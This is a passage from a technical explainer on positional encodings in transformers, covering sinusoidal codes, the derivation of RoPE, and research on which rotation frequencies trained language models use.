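angle i = p / β^i mod 2π, with β = b^(2/d)

Finding a digit of the position in base β and finding the angle of the matching circle both involve dividing the position by the same power of β and then discarding full cycles. In the eight-coordinate code β is 10, so the four circles correspond to units, tens, hundreds and thousands. At position 759, their angles are 759, 75.9, 7.59 and 0.759 radians before full turns are removed.

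The textbook *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) also starts from a number system, and another textbook, *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), describes the sinusoidal code as a continuous version of binary. The idea became more useful when people began to extend trained models to longer texts. In a follow-up post, Su lets the base vary from digit to digit, as it does in seconds, minutes, hours and days. *MrRoPE* (Tian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses such mixed bases to describe many of the extension methods in one framework.

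The comparison with digits is loose in two ways. The units digit repeats every 10 positions, but its circle repeats every 6.3. More importantly, β is only about 1.037 in the original transformer, so neighbouring circles turn at almost the same speed and are highly redundant over short gaps, whereas the tens digit of a number gives no information about the hundreds digit. The comparison explains why a few circles with very different speeds can cover a long range, but not why 256 circles are better than four, which has more to do with the smoothness of the distances.

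### The same spacing in the brain

Grid cells are neurons that help animals keep track of where they are. Each one fires at many places, which form a triangular lattice on the floor. The cells come in groups called modules, and all the cells in a module have the same lattice spacing. According to *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules*, the average ratio between the spacings of consecutive modules is roughly constant, with estimates between 1.4 and 1.7.

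*A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells* (Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian, 2015) argues that this arrangement saves neurons. Suppose an animal on an 8-metre track needs to know its position to within a metre. It needs eight neurons if each metre has its own, but only six if two neurons separate the halves of the track, two separate the quarters within each half, and two separate the eighths within each quarter.

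In their simplest model, each module narrows down the position left open by the next coarser one. If its spacing is smaller than that of the coarser module by a factor ρ, it has to tell ρ regions apart, which takes a number of neurons proportional to ρ. The factors for all the modules must multiply to R, the number of places the animal has to distinguish, and the total number of neurons is proportional to their sum. For a fixed product, the sum is smallest when all the factors are equal, so the spacings form a geometric ladder. With equal factors there are ln R / ln ρ modules, and the total is proportional to

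ρ ln R / ln ρ

which is smallest at ρ = e, about 2.72. A more elaborate model, which combines noisy signals from all the neurons, gives about 2.3. On a two-dimensional floor the predictions are 1.65 and 1.44, close to the average ratios of 1.64 and 1.42 in two sets of rodent measurements.

The argument for equal ratios carries over to transformers. If the code has to narrow down a position step by step and no step is special, every step should shrink the range by the same factor. The size of the ratio doesn't carry over, because a larger ratio needs more neurons per module in the brain, while a circle in a position code always takes two coordinates. A ladder with steps of e would cover a factor of 10,000 in about nine steps, but the original transformer takes 256.

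The economy argument also depends on each module resolving the ambiguity of the next finer one. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that modules with unrelated spacings could in theory resolve the ambiguity in combination, over a range much longer than the largest spacing. The full sinusoidal code has enough unrelated frequencies to work this way.

### Why 10,000?

The arguments from logarithmic distances, digits and economy of neurons all support a geometric ladder, but none of them singles out 10,000 as the base. In the distance calculation, the base only sets the gap at which distances stop growing. The digit comparison gives a lower limit. Four decimal digits can distinguish 10,000 positions, so the base should be at least as large as the longest text. Li notes that 10,000 is not the only mathematically correct choice.

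Vaswani and colleagues gave no reason for choosing 10,000. *LARNN* (2018), which describes a recurrent network with attention, uses powers of two for the wavelengths instead and says the reason for the original choice seems to be unknown. Su called 10,000 a compromise and said he would probably have picked 1,000.

The texts in the original experiments didn't require such a large base either. Vaswani and colleagues trained on individual sentences and noted that sentences in machine translation usually have fewer tokens than their vectors have coordinates. In a 512-token sentence, 133 of the 256 circles don't complete a turn. With a base of 1,000, 92 circles wouldn't complete one, and the slowest would still need about 6,100 tokens to do so.

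## Attaching the code: adding it to the input or rotating queries and keys

Vaswani and colleagues add their sinusoidal code to the input, so the token at position m enters the model as x_m + p_m, where x_m is its word embedding and p_m its position vector. This addition makes the attention score depend on the absolute positions of the two tokens as well as the gap between them. RoPE avoids this by rotating the queries and keys instead.

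### What adding the code does to the score

The addition formulas for sine and cosine show why a fixed rotation moves the sinusoidal code along by r tokens. For a circle with frequency θ, they give

sin((p + r)θ) = cos(rθ) sin(pθ) + sin(rθ) cos(pθ)

cos((p + r)θ) = −sin(rθ) sin(pθ) + cos(rθ) cos(pθ)

The multipliers cos(rθ) and sin(rθ) don't depend on p, so the same 2×2 matrix shifts every position by r tokens. *The Impact of Positional Encodings on Multilingual Compression* (2021) and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) both give this calculation. For the full code, one large matrix, T_r, has 256 of these 2×2 matrices along its diagonal.

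A model could use this to attend to the previous token. Each layer of the original transformer runs eight attention computations in parallel, called heads, and each head has its own query and key matrices, W_q and W_k. Suppose W_q shifts position codes back by one token and W_k leaves them unchanged. For a query at position m and a key at position n, the dot product of the position parts is then the sum of cos((m − 1 − n)θ_i) over the circles, which is largest when n = m − 1. In a real head, queries and keys have only 64 coordinates, so they can hold at most 32 of the 256 circles.

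But the score also contains the words. Leaving out the division by √d_k, it is

W_q(x_m + p_m) · W_k(x_n + p_n)

and multiplying this out gives four terms:

- word–word: W_q x_m · W_k x_n
- word–position: W_q x_m · W_k p_n
- position–word: W_q p_m · W_k x_n
- position–position: W_q p_m · W_k p_n

For example, suppose there is one circle with a frequency of 0.1 and both matrices leave vectors unchanged. The query's word vector is (2, 1) and the key's is (1, 1).

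| Query and key positions | Word–word | Word–position | Position–word | Position–position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 2 | 3 | 1.377 | 1.409 | 0.878 | 6.664 |
| 107 and 102 | 3 | −2.114 | −1.248 | 0.878 | 0.516 |

The gap is five tokens in both rows, but the score drops from 6.66 to 0.52. Each mixed term contains the position of only one token, so it changes when both tokens move together.

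The position–position term stays the same here only because the matrices leave their inputs unchanged. In general, it depends only on the gap between positions only if W_qᵀW_k commutes with every shift T_r. Because the circles all have different frequencies, the combined matrix would have to act on each circle separately and only rotate and rescale it. Training doesn't enforce this restriction, which allows just two free numbers per circle, or 512 in total, in a matrix with 262,144 entries.

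In *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, Ke, He and Liu (2020) plotted the four terms for a trained BERT, a language model that adds learned position vectors instead of sinusoidal ones. The two mixed terms looked nearly uniform, which suggests that the model gained little from them. Ke, He and Liu also objected to using the same matrices for words and positions, which are very different kinds of information. They dropped the mixed terms and gave positions their own matrices, and BERT's average on the GLUE language tests rose from 83.0 to 84.5. However, they also changed how the model handles the marker that represents the whole sentence, which may account for part of the gain.

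*Transformer-XL* (2019) keeps four terms but makes them depend on the gap. The sinusoidal vector for the gap replaces the key's position vector, and two learned vectors, the same at every position, replace the query's position part. This is necessary because the model reuses vectors from the previous stretch of text, and with added codes the fifth tokens of the old and new stretches would have the same position vector. In a comparison on Wikipedia articles, perplexity was 30.1 with the new score and 31.0 with the original added code.

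This design is still in use. According to *Beyond Sequence Order* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab chose a relative term of the same form over RoPE for Inkling, an open-weights model with 975 billion parameters, citing better quality and better results on long texts.

### Deriving RoPE

Relative terms like these usually require extra computation for every pair of tokens. Su (2021), in *Transformer Upgrade Path*, wanted to get relative position from an absolute code, which processes each token separately.

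Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, write this aim as an equation. Let f_q(x, m) be the query of a token with vector x at position m, and let f_k(x, n) be the key of a token at position n. They require

f_q(x_m, m) · f_k(x_n, n) = g(x_m, x_n, m − n)

for some function g. At position 0 the functions give the ordinary query q = W_q x_m and key k = W_k x_n.

Su and colleagues first solve this for vectors with two coordinates, treating each vector as a complex number with a length and an angle. Multiplying the query by the complex conjugate of the key multiplies their lengths and subtracts the key's angle from the query's. Su and colleagues require both the product of the lengths and the difference of the angles to depend on position only through the gap between the query's position and the key's. This is slightly stricter than necessary for attention, because the dot product is only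 the real part of the complex product.

Suppose first that the query and key are at the same position, so the gap is zero. The product of their lengths must then be the same at position m as at position 0, and the simplest solution is to leave both lengths unchanged. The difference between their angles must also stay the same, so position m must turn the query and key by the same angle, φ(m), whatever the words are.

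When the key is one token after the query, the gap is the same for every m, so φ(m + 1) − φ(m) must be a constant, θ. We also know that φ(0) = 0, so φ(m) = mθ.

Position therefore multiplies the query by e^(imθ) and the key by e^(inθ), where i is the square root of −1. The score is

Re[q e^(imθ) (k e^(inθ))*] = Re[q k* e^(i(m − n)θ)]

Re means the real part, and the star means the complex conjugate.

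Another solution changes the lengths by opposite factors, e^(cm) for queries and e^(−cn) for keys, whose product still depends only on the gap. But if the keys shrink along the text, the queries grow without limit, and vice versa. Only circles keep both vectors bounded, so the inward spirals that Wang and colleagues found for word vectors don't help here.

The same result is easy to see with matrices. Let R(φ) be the 2×2 matrix with rows (cos φ, −sin φ) and (sin φ, cos φ), which turns a vector through the angle φ. Transposing it reverses the turn, and successive turns add, so

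(R(mθ) q) · (R(nθ) k) = qᵀ R(mθ)ᵀ R(nθ) k = qᵀ R((n − m)θ) k

For longer vectors, RoPE splits the coordinates into pairs and rotates pair i at frequency θ_i from the geometric sequence. The full dot product is the sum of the pairs' dot products, so it also depends on position only through the gap between the query and key positions.

### The score as a sum of waves

From here on, r is the gap m − n, since k now stands for a key. If a pair has coordinates (q_x, q_y) in the query and (k_x, k_y) in the key, its contribution to the score is

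a cos(rθ) + b sin(rθ), with a = q_x k_x + q_y k_y and b = q_x k_y − q_y k_x

Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, write out the sum over all pairs:

score = Σ (a_i cos(rθ_i) + b_i sin(rθ_i))

The content of the two tokens sets the coefficients a_i and b_i, and the ladder sets the frequencies. The coefficient a_i is the ordinary dot product for coordinate pair i, and it is that pair's whole contribution when the gap is zero. Cosines have the same value for r and −r, so the sine term is needed for the score to differ between a token five places back and one five places ahead.

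We can check this with the earlier example, which used a frequency of 0.1, a query of (2, 1) and a key of (1, 1).

| Query and key positions | Rotated query | Rotated key | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 2 | (0.885, 2.053) | (0.781, 1.179) | 3.11 |
| 107 and 102 | (0.374, −2.205) | (−0.014, −1.414) | 3.11 |

The rotated vectors differ between the two rows, but their dot products are the same. With a = 3 and b = 1, the formula also gives 3 cos 0.5 + sin 0.5 = 3.11.

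### A screw line for every key

If we keep a key's content fixed and increase its position, each pair of coordinates goes round a circle, and the whole vector traces a screw line with no drift. The engineer chooses the frequencies, but the key's content determines the radii, because circle i has radius |k_i|, the length of pair i. The pair (1, 1) goes round a circle of radius √2, and the pair (3, 3) moves three times as far per token at the same frequency. If both coordinates are zero, the pair doesn't move, and its frequency contributes nothing to any score with that key. Rotation leaves the length of a vector unchanged, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes, so the radii are the same at every position.

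The sinusoidal code gives every circle a radius of 1, whatever the word. The key matrix can then resize these circles, but it makes the same change for every word. It also generally turns the circles into ellipses, so the positions are no longer equally spaced. RoPE applies its rotation after the key matrix, so its circles stay round.

The screw line shows where one key would be at other positions. Successive keys in a real text don't lie on a single screw line, because each token has its own key and therefore its own radii.

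Writing |q_i| for the length of the query's pair, we can also express the contribution of pair i as

|q_i| |k_i| cos(rθ_i − φ_i)

where φ_i is the angle from the query's pair to the key's pair. Training can make a frequency matter more or less by changing the lengths, and it can change where the wave peaks by changing the angle. The lengths also help researchers find out which frequencies a trained model uses.

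### Does attention fade with distance?

Su and colleagues count decay with distance among RoPE's advantages. Their argument is an upper bound on the score. Let h_i be the complex product q_i k_i* for pair i, and let S_j be the sum of j arrows of length 1, pointing at the angles rθ_0, rθ_1 and so on up to rθ_(j−1). Rearranging the score as a sum of differences gives

|score| ≤ max |h_(i+1) − h_i| × (|S_1| + |S_2| + … + |S_(d/2)|)

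where the coefficient after the last one counts as zero. The first factor depends on the content and the second on the gap. At a gap of zero all the arrows point the same way, so S_j has length j. At larger gaps they point in different directions and partly cancel. Su and colleagues plot the average length of these sums, which falls as the gap grows.

The upper bound can fall without the score falling. Chen and his co-authors object that the bound can remain very large, because it depends on the size of the queries and keys. They also report that the sum in the second factor is always greater than d. Suppose every coefficient equals h. The largest change is then |h|, at the end of the list, so the bound is more than d|h|. But the score is the sum of d/2 waves of size |h|, so it can't exceed d|h|/2 at any gap. That is less than half the bound, so the bound places no further limit on the score.

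One practical reason to doubt the decay was that LLaMA models trained on 2,048-token sequences failed at position 3,000, even when the evidence they needed was only 100 tokens back. If distant tokens simply faded, the extra early text shouldn't have mattered so much.

For some queries and keys, the score does fall as the gap between positions grows. If the query and key are the same vector and all its pairs have length 1, the score is the sum of cosines from the sinusoidal code. With 128 coordinates, it starts at 64 and falls by about 16 for each tenfold increase in the gap, until the gap approaches 10,000.

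Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, argue that this case is unrealistic because the query and key already point in the same direction. If they start out misaligned, increasing the gap can raise the score. Barbero and colleagues also consider queries and keys whose coordinates are drawn independently from a bell curve. Rotating such a vector gives a random vector with the same distribution, so the average score is zero at every gap. When they fixed a random query and key and varied only the gap, they again saw no clear decay.

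They also prove that for any non-zero query and any chosen gap t, some key gives the highest score at exactly that gap. To construct it, turn each pair of the query by tθ_i and use the result as the key. The score at a gap of r is then

Σ |q_i|² cos((r − t)θ_i)

All the cosines equal 1 when r = t. At any other whole-number gap, none of them equals 1, because no circle at these frequencies makes a whole number of turns over r − t tokens.

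For example, suppose the frequencies are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, every pair in the query has length 1, and the chosen gap is 100. A token 100 places back scores 4, its neighbours at gaps of 99 and 101 score 3.54, and a token at a gap of zero scores 1.56. Scaling up the query vector increases these differences, so softmax can put almost all the weight on the chosen gap in a text of limited length.

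With t = 1, this construction gives a head that always attends to the previous token. Barbero and colleagues found heads that work in much the same way in Gemma 7B, a Google language model. They also proved that a single head with no position code can't attend to the previous token in every text, because two copies of the same token get the same score.

RoPE therefore doesn't force attention to weaken with distance, although a model can learn queries and keys that make it do so. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* proposes a different decay property and uses it to derive a lower limit on the base.

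### Using RoPE in a model

Su and colleagues compared RoPE with the added sinusoidal code on English-to-German translation. RoPE scored 27.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, and the sinusoidal code scored 27.3, a difference too small to show much. They also report that BERT's training loss fell faster with RoPE.

RoPE rotates queries and keys in every layer, so each layer's attention scores depend directly on the gaps between token positions. It usually leaves the values unrotated, so the rotation affects how much weight each token gets but doesn't directly change the values that attention averages.

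The d in the frequency formula is now the number of coordinates in one head, not in the whole embedding. LLaMA 7B has 4,096-coordinate embeddings and 32 heads, so each head has 128 coordinates and 64 circles. The frequencies cover almost the same range as in the original transformer, but in larger steps, with each frequency about 0.866 times the one before instead of 0.965 times.

Su and colleagues rotate the vector without multiplying it by the full rotation matrix, which would waste time because most of the matrix's entries are zero. They copy the vector, swap the two coordinates in each pair of the copy, and change one sign in each pair. Then they multiply the original by a list of cosines and the copy by a list of sines, entry by entry, and add the results.

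When a model generates text, it stores the keys of earlier tokens for reuse. It can store them already rotated, since each rotation depends only on the key's own position. For each new token, it rotates only the new query and key. Li warns that the software must keep each token's position number the same, even when it pads a text or reuses stored keys, because otherwise the gaps between positions will be wrong.

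Rotating each vector separately also makes RoPE compatible with linear attention, which needs less computation because it avoids computing a score for every pair of tokens. Su and colleagues rotate the vectors in the weighted sum but not in the total that normalises it, to avoid dividing by zero. The weights can then be negative and no longer have to add up to one.

A model can also rotate only some of its coordinates. Pythia, a family of open language models, rotates a quarter of them, according to Liu and colleagues. The unrotated coordinates compare content the same way however far apart the tokens are. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models from scratch on two datasets and compared the models' perplexities.

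| Dataset | No position code | Full rotation | Partial rotation (three quarters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 4.859 | 4.463 | 4.454 |
| FlanV2 (instructions) | 6.643 | 6.443 | 6.456 |

Partial rotation kept nearly all the benefit of full RoPE on both datasets. Leaving only the slowest circles unrotated gave slightly lower perplexities than either.

### Two ways to pair the coordinates

Programmers pair the coordinates in two ways. Su and colleagues pair neighbours, the first with the second and the third with the fourth. Other implementations split the vector in half and pair each coordinate in the first half with the one at the same position in the second, as *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Neither is better, because they differ only in the order of the coordinates, and a model can learn its query and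 key matrices for either order.

A model trained with one pairing and run with the other can compute the wrong attention scores. Suppose a head has four coordinates and frequencies of 1 and 0.01, and the query and key are both (0, 0, 1, 1). With neighbouring pairs, both non-zero coordinates belong to the slow circle, and the score at a gap of three tokens is 2 cos 0.03, or just under 2. With split halves, the third coordinate moves to the fast circle, and the score is cos 3 + cos 0.03, or about 0.01.

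The program raises no error, because the vectors have the same size in both cases. The score is also correct at a gap of zero, so a test with a single token can't reveal the mistake. To convert a model from one pairing to the other, a programmer has to reorder the rows of its query and key matrices to match.

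## Finding out which frequencies a trained model uses

Researchers can see which circles a trained model relies on by measuring the lengths of its query and key pairs. They agree that models use the circles very unevenly and rely mostly on the slow ones, but they disagree about what the slow circles do.

### Measuring usage

Pair i can contribute at most |q_i| |k_i| to a score, where |q_i| and |k_i| are the pair's lengths in the query and key. Barbero and colleagues therefore ran texts through a model and averaged these lengths over all tokens.

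Another method uses less compute and needs no text. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) adds up the absolute values in each row of the query matrix, assuming that training shrinks the rows a model doesn't use. The rows must first be sorted by frequency because, in models that pair coordinates across the two halves of a vector, the last coordinates in memory don't all have low frequencies.

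Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, measure the contribution to the score instead. From the coefficients a_i and b_i of each pair's cosine and sine, they define its energy as

E_i = average of (a_i² + b_i²)

over many texts and many pairs of tokens. Dividing E_i by the total gives each frequency's share. This is closer to the older measure than it looks, because a_i² + b_i² always equals |q_i|² |k_i|². For the query (2, 1) and key (1, 1) from the earlier example, a = 3 and b = 1, so the energy is 10, which is the product of the squared lengths, 5 and 2. The main difference is that the energy measure multiplies the lengths before averaging, so a long query counts only if the keys it meets are long too.

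Neither measure shows whether a circle changes the attention weights. If a pair adds the same amount to every token's score, softmax cancels that amount, however large the pair is. Researchers therefore also alter pairs in a trained model and check whether its predictions get worse.

### Fast and slow circles in Gemma 7B

Each head of Gemma 7B has 256 coordinates, paired into 128 circles. Barbero and colleagues averaged the lengths of the queries and keys on each circle over ten Shakespeare quotations and the 16 heads in each layer. In every layer, these lengths were by far the greatest on the slowest circles. The value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern, so the rotation is the likely cause.

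The model made some use of the fastest circles in its first and last layers. Two of the 16 heads in the first layer stood out, one attending from each token to itself and the other to the previous token. Barbero and colleagues could reliably identify such positional heads by looking for heavy use of the fastest circles. They couldn't say what purpose a head that attends only to its own token would serve, and suggested it might be a fault of training.

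Fast circles suit these heads because their contribution falls quickly as the gap changes. If a query and key line up exactly at one gap, a circle with frequency 1 contributes 46% less one token further on, while the slowest circle takes about 10,000 tokens to drop by the same amount.

That steadiness is also why Barbero and colleagues suspect the slowest circles carry meaning. A head that attends to a particular kind of word needs a score that depends on the word and hardly at all on its distance. In one Gemma head, each token attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. The head uses fast circles to pick out the previous position, and Barbero and colleagues believe it uses a slow one to pick out the start marker.

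Every circle turns as the distance between tokens grows, so a head with a single circle provably can't keep nearly all its attention on a chosen token once the text is long enough.

### A band that recurs across models

In *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in other models, using 4,096 tokens of Wikipedia text. In each model they found a band, meaning a pair or narrow group of pairs that stays large for every token. To locate it, they took the pair that was most often the largest in each head and averaged these pairs' numbers over all heads and layers.

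They then removed the rotation from the slowest pairs and measured perplexity without retraining the model. The table also gives the angle the band turns through over the training length, which can be calculated from the base and the pair's number.

| Model | Training length | Base | Band (pair number) | Turn of the band | Perplexity, full RoPE | Slowest 10% unrotated | Slowest 25% unrotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
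| Gemma 7B | 8k | 10,000 | 117 of 128 | 110° | 2.52 | 2.70 | 81.66 |
| Llama-2 7B | 4k | 10,000 | 54 of 64 | 110° | 2.54 | 2.58 | over 100 |
| Llama-3 8B | 8k | 500,000 | 43 of 64 | 60° | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40k | 1,000,000 | 51 of 64 | 40° | 6.22 | 6.22 | 6.22 |
| Phi-3 Small | 8k | 1,000,000 | 37 of 64 | 170° | 2.84 | 46.11 | 46.36 |

Oka and colleagues conclude that models make little use of the slower pairs, those below the band. Removing the rotation from those pairs usually changes little, but also removing it from pairs inside the band ruins Gemma and Llama-2.

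The result for Qwen3 is harder to interpret. Its band is among the slowest quarter of its pairs, so it lost its rotation too, and perplexity still didn't change. But over 4,096 tokens, even the fastest circle in that quarter turns by only 7 degrees, compared with 235 degrees for the corresponding circle in Llama-2. A test on 4,096 tokens therefore can't show what Qwen3's band does in a text of 40,000 tokens.

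Phi-3 is the exception. Oka and colleagues attribute the damage to its sparse attention, in which each head can attend to only some of the earlier tokens. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the geometry. The slowest tenth of Phi-3's circles turn by at most about one degree in the test, so removing the rotation changes each pair's contribution by no more than 2% of the pair's size. It seems at least as likely that the test altered this model incorrectly.

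To find out what determines the band's position, they trained small models on Wikipedia with different training lengths and bases. The band was absent after one pass through the data, present by the sixth, and stable for the remaining 199. With a base of 10,000, the band was at pair 30 of 64 for a training length of 512 tokens, pair 46 for 1,024, and pair 52 for 2,048. With a base of 500,000, it was near pair 17 at all three lengths.

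They explain the band's place by how much a cosine varies over the training window. A very slow circle hardly varies at all, and a fast one has a variance of about 1/2. The variance is highest, at 0.54, when

θ = 3.657/L

which is a turn of about 210 degrees over the training length. This is a weak reason to prefer one circle, since every fast circle has almost as much variance.

In the five large models, the formula's predicted pair number for the band is roughly right, usually about 10% too low. Frequency falls geometrically with pair number, so the error in frequency is larger. Llama-3's band turns about a third as fast as predicted, and Qwen3's less than a fifth as fast. For the small models, Oka and colleagues checked the formula only where the base equalled the training length. With a base of 500,000 and a training length of 2,048, the formula predicts pair 31, but the band was at pair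 17, which turns about 18 times as fast. Averaging over heads may contribute to the error, because a few heads with fast bands can pull the average away from where most bands lie.

### Frequency entropy

An average length also hides how a pair changes along the text. Oka, Hanafusa and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Rotary Position Embeddings Through Frequency Entropy*, treat the length |q_i| at successive tokens as a signal. They split it into waves, convert the power of each wave into a share p_k of the total, and calculate the entropy

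H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

which they rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The value is low if a few waves make up most of the signal and high if many do. These waves describe how a pair's length changes along the text, so their frequencies are not the θ_i of the ladder.

The group's Japanese summary, *周波数エントロピーによる位置埋込みの解明* (岡, 花房 and colleagues, 2026), describes two versions of the measure. The first computes entropy over windows of 1,024 tokens, and low values identify bands, whose length stays high throughout. The second computes it over the whole text with the constant part removed, and low values identify pairs whose length rises and falls regularly.

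They applied both to Llama 4 Scout, which has some layers with RoPE and some with no position code. Only the RoPE layers had rhythmic pairs. RoPE can't produce the rhythm directly, because rotation doesn't change a pair's length, so either the rhythm is already in the vectors that enter the layer, or the measurement paired the wrong coordinates.

The layers without RoPE also had bands, and more of them than the RoPE layers. A pair can therefore become large without helping to measure distance.

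Next they shrank selected query and key pairs in four trained models. Perplexity rose when they shrank the bands and fell slightly when they shrank the rhythmic pairs, so the rhythmic pairs seem redundant. Reducing the rhythmic pairs and those with unusually high entropy to a tenth of their size changed scores on three standard benchmarks by less than one point. Eight of the 12 scores stayed the same to two decimal places, possibly because few pairs met the criteria in some models.

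Oka, Hanafusa and colleagues conclude that bands occur at different places in different layers. They think earlier studies disagreed about whether fast or slow circles matter because those studies looked at different layers.

### The field and resolution of a circle

Wu and colleagues offer a different account, in which the training data determines which circles a model uses. Their starting point is how well one circle can tell distances apart. They define the contrast at a gap of r tokens as

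D(r) = 1 − cos(rθ)

This is half the squared distance between two points r tokens apart on a circle of radius 1. It grows until the points are half a turn apart and then shrinks, so a circle can order distances only up to π/θ tokens, or half a wavelength. They call this limit the circle's field.

The resolution length is the smallest gap at which the contrast reaches a chosen threshold τ. It equals arccos(1 − τ)/θ. These are the values for the four circles of the eight-coordinate code at τ = 0.5.

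| Frequency | Field (tokens) | Resolution length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 31 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 314 | 105 |
| 0.001 | 3,142 | 1,047 |

Slowing a circle widens its field and coarsens its resolution by the same factor. Wu and colleagues also use this trade-off to explain when stretching a ladder of frequencies helps.

Suppose that a prediction depends on tokens up to W places back, the dependency width, and that some distances matter more than others. Wu and colleagues require the circle's field to cover this width, so θ can be at most π/W. Among the frequencies within this limit, they look for the one with the highest average contrast over the relevant distances.

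The best frequency is θ = π/W, which gives a circle with a wavelength of 2W. The proof uses the derivative of the contrast with respect to θ, which is r sin(rθ). If θ is below π/W, then rθ lies between 0 and π for every relevant distance above zero, so the derivative is positive. Raising the frequency therefore raises the contrast at all these distances, so the best choice is the highest frequency allowed.

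The constant π comes from the requirement about the field. Suppose a token's importance falls in a straight line from its maximum at distance 0 to zero at distance W. The average contrast is then 0.59 at frequency π/W and 1, the highest possible value, at twice that frequency. A head with several circles doesn't need each one to order the distances by itself, because other circles can resolve its ambiguity, as a clock's hour hand does for the minute hand. The inverse relation doesn't depend on the requirement. Doubling W halves the best frequency as long as the pattern of importance keeps its shape.

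### Testing the π/W rule

Wu and colleagues first tested the rule on artificial sequences of 4,096 numbers, divided into blocks. Each block had a hidden value of 1 or −1, and each number in it was that value plus random noise. The model had to predict the number 16 places back. Only the block length B changed between runs, ranging from 32 to 2,048.

They trained a small attention-only network on each version and summarised its energies with a weighted geometric mean of the frequencies. This effective frequency fell as the blocks grew, and fitting c/B to the results gave c = 3.02, within 4% of π.

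The inverse relation is good evidence that data can move a model's frequencies, since the training length and base stayed the same throughout. Wu and colleagues' choice of width is less convincing. They set W to B, the range over which the numbers resemble each other, but when they discuss lookup tasks, they use the fixed gap to the answer. The answer here is always 16 tokens back, so by that rule W would be 16 in every run and the frequency shouldn't move. The networks trained for only 200 steps, so they had probably learned to estimate the block's value from nearby numbers but not yet to find the exact one, which would explain why the block length mattered.

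Wu and colleagues next trained separate 12-layer models on school-style maths problems from iGSM, a generator that lets the user choose the number of operations. The problems had 2, 5 or 10 operations, and all the models had a context length of 2,048 and a base of 100,000. With more operations, a solution depends on words further back in the problem. The researchers confirmed this by measuring how much information tokens share at each distance. The models trained on longer problems used lower frequencies across their layers. This supports the direction of the rule but not the constant, and the longer problems also differ in difficulty.

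They also measured Qwen2.5-1.5B before and after training. With random weights, the energy was spread almost evenly over the frequencies. After training, most of it was on a limited range of slow circles, and the pattern was nearly the same for general instructions as for maths problems. The concentration therefore comes from training, and the model uses much the same circles for different texts. Both results are compatible with either view of the slow circles.

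Wu and colleagues expect a model of natural language to need a range of frequencies rather than a single best one, because some words depend on their neighbours and others on something pages earlier. They suggest that the broader dependencies dominate the total and produce the band. Longer training texts contain more distant dependencies, which would explain why the band can move to lower frequencies as the training length grows.

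### Do slow circles carry meaning or measure distance?

Wu and colleagues object that a slowly changing score still changes with distance. They see a slow circle as a coarse measure of distance, whereas Barbero and colleagues see it as a channel for meaning that the rotation slightly disturbs.

Barbero and colleagues are probably right about the very slowest circles. Llama-3's slowest circle turns by about one degree over the model's training length, which is too little to measure distance, so it can only compare content. The remaining dispute is about the band, which turns by 40 to 170 degrees over the training length in the five large models.

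In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on which frequencies carry meaning. They gave Gemma-2 2B a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, swapped parts of the list, and checked whether attention followed the words or stayed at the same positions. They prove that attention can do both only if it is spread evenly. They treated each circle as a tiny attention head so that they could test every frequency separately. Attention followed the words on slow circles and stayed at the same positions on moderately fast ones. On the fastest circles, some heads spread attention evenly.

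A circle that hardly turns can't be sensitive to position, so part of this result was inevitable. But the slow circles in Gemma-2 must distinguish between words, because attention would have been uniform if their pairs had been the same for every word.

Urrutia and colleagues also trained one-head models with a single circle. These models could look up a symbol by its position only if the circle was fast enough, and by its content only if the circle was slow enough.

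A forum post, *Massive Activations in DroPE*, supports the same conclusion. In Llama-2 7B, disrupting the unusually large query and key values, which lie mostly on slow circles, degraded the use of facts from the text by 94% and the use of facts stored in the model's weights by 25%. The model also completely lost its ability to find a password hidden in a long text. That task depends mainly on recognising the password, though the test doesn't rule out that the model also uses approximate distance.

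The band's position among the frequencies supports Wu and colleagues. If the band served only as a steady channel for meaning, the slowest circles would work best, but Llama-3 has about 20 circles slower than its band. Longer training texts can shift the band to slower circles, but this doesn't favor either explanation, because a channel for meaning would also need slower circles to stay aligned over a longer text.

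The damage from removing the band's rotation is also ambiguous. An unrotated pair scores every token as if it were at a gap of zero, which can disrupt comparisons of content as well as measurements of distance. Models don't seem to need this rotation if they are trained without it. Removing it from the slowest quarter of pairs raised a trained Gemma 7B's perplexity from 2.5 to 82, but the smaller Gemma models that Barbero and colleagues trained without it from the start did no worse.

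*LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) made the frequencies trainable in models with 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. The fast circles stayed close to their original speeds, but training drove the slowest towards zero, so that they carry content almost unaffected by position. One circle came to dominate the effect of distance on the score, lowering the score of more distant tokens almost regardless of what the words were. Its wavelength was about 2.2 times the training length in all six runs measured, compared with the 2 times that the π/W rule gives if dependencies extend across the whole window.

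These models seem to use the slowest circles to compare content and a somewhat faster one to measure distance across the whole text. Ordinary RoPE models may do the same with a less clear separation. Karypis and colleagues found no dominant circle in models of the same size with fixed frequencies. Distance had a much weaker effect in those models, and several circles contributed to it.

Two changes to one trained model would help settle whether it uses the band to measure distance or to carry meaning. Both would be tested on texts close to the training length, where the band turns appreciably. The first change fixes the band's rotation at the angle of a typical gap between tokens, but leaves each token's content in place. If the model uses the band to measure distance, this should do more damage than the second change, which keeps the rotation and gives every token the same average query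 and key in the band's pairs. The second should do more damage if the band carries meaning.

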